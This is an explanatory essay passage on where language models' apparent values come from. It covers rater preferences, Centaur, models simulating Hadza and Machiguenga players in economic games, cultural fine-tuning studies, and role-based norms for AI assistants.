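The agents in the cooking game learned only from how players handled onions. Language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, learn from far more varied material, but little of it records choices people made when they had something to lose.

### Where a model's apparent values come from

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in an enormous collection of writing, and in doing so it learns what people write about generosity, honesty and revenge. Writing is a kind of behavior, but the sentence "we always share our meat" shows what someone wrote about sharing, not whether she shared. What a model learns about a group also depends on who wrote the text, and much of the text about the Hadza comes from visitors.

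Developers then usually pay people to compare pairs of answers, and train the model to produce the kind of answer that raters prefer. These comparisons are choices, so they do count as behavioral data. A common way to use them is to give each answer a score r and assume that

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A's score is 1 point higher than answer B's, a rater should pick A about 73 percent of the time. Training finds the scores that best fit the ratings, which is revealed preference applied to text. But raters choose between two answers, often under guidelines that the developer wrote. Their ratings show what they consider a good chatbot reply, and may not show how they would divide their own money.

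Many developers also write down principles and train the model to follow them. These principles are statements of what the developer wants, so they are not behavioral data.

A few research models learn directly from records of choices in experiments. These models are the most similar to the methods that infer values from economic games.

### Centaur

The best-known of these models is Centaur (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024). The researchers started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that anyone can download from Meta, and trained it further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made 10.7 million choices. The training adjusted the model only to predict what each participant did, not to reproduce the instructions.

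The researchers held back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur's average score on these participants' choices was equivalent to assigning a probability of about 64 percent to each choice they made. The figure was about 56 percent for Llama without the extra training, and 57 percent for models psychologists had designed for particular experiments. Centaur beat those specialized models in almost every experiment. It also predicted choices in kinds of experiment missing from its training data, including economic games.

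Much of this advantage may come from Centaur's access to each participant's earlier choices. When Binz and colleagues withheld those choices in two experiments, Centaur predicted about as well as the specialized models.

Critics have mostly questioned what such predictions explain. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that hidden regularities in the training data may account for Centaur's success, and that matching people's behavior doesn't show that the model works the way people do. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) credits the project with putting data from many experiments into one format, but stresses that prediction is limited as a form of explanation.

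Using Centaur to learn values raises a further problem. Even a model that could predict with near certainty that a woman will offer half in the ultimatum game might not show whether she likes equal splits or fears a refusal. It would predict her mistakes and angry punishments as accurately as the choices she is proud of, without distinguishing between them. A shop could use the same predictions to sell her things she will regret buying.

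Coverage is also limited. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that their data are strongly biased toward people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies, and that they neglected experiments with information about individual differences. Centaur's success in predicting the choices of students and online participants therefore gives little reason to trust its predictions about a Machiguenga proposer.

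### Asking a model to play as someone else

Ordinary language models have a similar bias. Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, gave questions from the World Values Survey to OpenAI's GPT and compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 countries. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less GPT's answers resembled those of its people (a correlation of −0.70 across 49 countries).

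Newer models, including Chinese ones, still show this bias. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) found that two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT-5 all gave answers close to those of Americans. Prompting models in the local language doesn't reliably reduce the bias. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) asked models to answer as survey respondents from four cities in a test of attitudes to risk. The models' choices for Hong Kong and Nanjing were further from the real data in Chinese than in English.

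The most direct comparison with the first cross-cultural project comes from González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025), in *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*. They instructed GPT-3.5 to respond as a representative member of the Hadza, Machiguenga, Tsimane', Aché, Orma or Yanomami. For each people, a program searched Google for its characteristics, retrieved the most relevant passages, and had a language model write a cultural profile, which was included in GPT-3.5's instructions. The stake was a day's wage, as in the field. GPT-3.5 answered yes or no to every split from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10, and they repeated each task 100 times.

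The simulated Machiguenga and Tsimane' were more selfish than the simulated Aché, which roughly fits the ultimatum offers in the field. None of the six behaved like a pure money maximizer. But the simulated responders consistently refused more offers than real ones had, which is a serious error because the real Tsimane', Aché and Machiguenga refused only one offer between them. González Bonorino and colleagues suggest that the profiles may reflect how much more market-integrated these peoples have become since the fieldwork. That is possible, but one could explain away almost any mismatch like this.

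The matches are also weaker evidence than they look. Henrich's results are famous and may well have been in GPT-3.5's training data, in which case the model could have reproduced the Machiguenga's low offers without inferring them from the profile. The two sets of results are also hard to compare directly, because a dictator in the field names one amount, whereas the model could say yes to several. The 100 repetitions measure variation in GPT-3.5's answers rather than variation among the Machiguenga.

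The researchers propose a much better test: simulating a people who have never played the game, then running the experiment in the field. They have already made a prediction for the Yanomami, for whom they found no earlier experiments. The simulated Yanomami gave relatively little but often refused low offers.

### How closely models play like people

Many models can't play like a typical experimental subject, which is easier than playing like a Tsimane' villager. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve models that anyone can download. A model counted as matching people if its average was reliably within 10 percentage points of the human figure in the public goods game, or within 5 points in the other two games.

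| Behavior | Human benchmark | Models that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods contribution, round 1 | 50% | 8 of 11 |
| Public goods contribution, round 10 | 15% | 0 of 11 |
| Ultimatum offer | 40% | 1 of 12 |
| Dictator gift | 28% | 0 of 12 |

People's contributions fall as they learn what others do, but seven of the eleven models contributed more at the end than at the start. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found a similar pattern using the rules from Herrmann and colleagues' experiments in sixteen cities. Contributions by students in St. Gallen declined, while those by Qwen 2.5 models stayed flat or rose, regardless of model size.

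Bin Tareaf also checked whether models were responding to the game or recalling how people usually play it. In one version of the ultimatum game, a responder who refused received 40 points, so the models should have refused any offer below 40. Only one model did so consistently. Another refused offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, as if it were following the familiar human habit of refusing less than about a third of the total. A third model accepted offers of 10, even though refusing would have earned it 40. Irrelevant details also affected the models' choices. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points.

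All twelve models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so these failures are weak evidence about the strongest models now available. The one model that handled the changed payoffs correctly was also the only one trained to reason step by step, which suggests that better reasoning helps. But better reasoning does not necessarily make a model play more like a person. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models tend to free-ride in public goods games.

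The same study shows that similar outcomes can come from different behavior. In a game where players could join a group that rewarded and punished its members, Llama-3.3-70B contributed an average of 18.7 tokens and people 18.3. But people punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, while every model rewarded more often than it punished.

A model's generous offers can be as ambiguous as a person's. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How does AI Distribute the pie?*, found that models often made ultimatum offers that looked altruistic, but that they reasoned about the risk of refusal. The dictator game helps separate these motives, as it does with people, because the other player can't refuse. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, gave both games to ten leading models, and only five offered more when the other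 player could refuse. The risk of refusal is therefore a poor explanation for what the other five gave.

*Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) is more favorable, reporting a good match between model and human behavior in game experiments. But researchers can choose from so many models, games and prompts that both good and bad matches are easy to find, so a match in one game is weak evidence that there will be a match in another.

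Differences between simulated cultures need the same caution. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that models' cooperation in a public goods game often fell faster and further with Vietnamese prompts than with English ones. This shows that the prompt's language affects how the models play. It would be evidence about Vietnamese people only if they showed the same pattern in the same game.

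### Training models on cultural norms

Some researchers train a culture into the model instead of describing it in the prompt. In *CultureRL*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) began with World Values Survey questions on which the majority view differs between countries, and kept 62 that concern core cultural themes such as gender roles and family obligations. For each country, they rewrote the majority answer to each question as a norm. A small Qwen model then answered questions, and a second model compared its answers with the relevant norms. An answer scored +1 if it supported at least one norm, −1 if it contradicted any, and 0 if it was unrelated or evasive.

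This reward ignores the size of the majority. If 55 percent of a country's people think work should come before leisure, a model gets +1 for agreeing and −1 for disagreeing, just as it would if 95 percent thought so. The highest-scoring model always agrees with the majority, so its answers never reflect the views of the other 45 percent.

Zhao and colleagues scored the models mainly by how closely their answers matched each country's survey responses, with 100 meaning a perfect match. Training a separate model for each country raised the score from 71 to 86 for Iraq, but only from 74 to 77 for the United States. Since the training norms came from the same survey, these scores partly measure how well the models learned what they were trained on. In a more independent test, the models had to identify offensive or hateful text in nine languages. A single model trained on data from all nine countries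 improved from 35 to 62 in Chinese but got slightly worse in Bengali.

Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025), in *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, tried to imitate how people pick up norms from those around them. They used a large model to write conversations between characters in culturally adapted settings, such as a teahouse in Suzhou instead of a bar in London. They then trained smaller models on these conversations and on descriptions of what each speaker intended, and measured how far the models' answers were from World Values Survey responses in five countries. The average distance fell from 0.60 to 0.51 for one Llama model, but didn't fall for the largest Qwen model they tested. Nobody from Suzhou took part in the conversations, so the smaller models were learning from a larger model's portrayal of how people there behave.

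The scores in both methods rely heavily on survey answers, which can be a poor guide to what people do with real money.

Gonzalez-Bonorino, Biriukova and Capra (2026), in *Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors*, distinguished whether a model has learned what its trainers taught it from whether it resembles people, since a single score can conflate the two. They took each country's scores for six traits, including trust and altruism, from the Global Preferences Survey and kept only whether each score was above or below zero. For each of 16 countries, they trained a version of Llama to prefer responses that matched these signs.

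The training worked on trust, in that the models' answers to new questions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the scores used to train them, compared with −0.07 when a prompt simply named the country. But the correlation with real people's answers to the same questions was only 0.32, and with so few countries the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −0.22 to 0.77. The method also produces caricatures, because it uses only whether a country scores above or below zero on each trait. The United States scored above zero on all six traits and Mexico below zero on all six, so the researchers trained the "Mexican" model to prefer the opposite response to the "American" one in every scenario. Russia also scored below zero on all six, so the method can't distinguish it from Mexico.

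### Norms for the role of an AI system

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects the idea that AI systems should be aligned with the preferences of a user, a developer or humanity as a whole. It disputes that preferences adequately represent human values, and that human rationality amounts to satisfying preferences as far as possible. It proposes instead that an AI system should meet standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a relevant stake should negotiate and agree on these standards.

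An assistant that manages a farmer's money could avoid much of the guessing about her motives by following the standards of a good bookkeeper. A system built on inferred preferences has to work out why she once gave 30 out of 100 in an economic game before it can decide what to give next time. A good bookkeeper doesn't need to know why, because he pays what she has authorized and asks before giving anything away. These standards come from what people need from bookkeepers, so the assistant doesn't have to infer them from her past gifts.

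But a role rarely determines every choice. If the farmer asks the assistant to choose a wedding present, it has to estimate how much she would want to spend, which raises the same difficulties as before. They do less harm here because the role limits what the assistant may do with a wrong guess.

A more serious objection is that someone has to decide who counts as a stakeholder in the negotiation, and companies and governments have much more bargaining power than a Hadza camp. *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025) simulates such talks between agents built from World Values Survey data. This could help find possible compromises with little effort, but a simulated Hadza can't consent on behalf of real ones, and given models' record of imitating small-scale societies, there is little reason to trust that it would accept the same terms they would.

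People can also agree on bad norms, or maintain norms that few of them endorse. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, therefore checked models' answers against human rights charters as well as against the values of WEIRD countries. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want standards that promote mutual benefit and limit harm, which would exclude a rule that serves a majority at a minority's expense. Applying that test requires judging what counts as harm, which cultures also disagree about.

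Finally, researchers have to find out what people expect of an AI system in a given role. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants rated how appropriate various choices would be in dictator and ultimatum games when a language model acted on someone's behalf. In the dictator game, they rated the same split as most appropriate whether a model or a person made the choice. If this holds elsewhere, developers could learn a good deal from existing norms for human agents. But those norms differ between communities, as the sharing rules of the BaYaka and the Bandongo do. Researchers could ask people in both communities what an assistant should do when a neighbor asks it for some of its owner's money.
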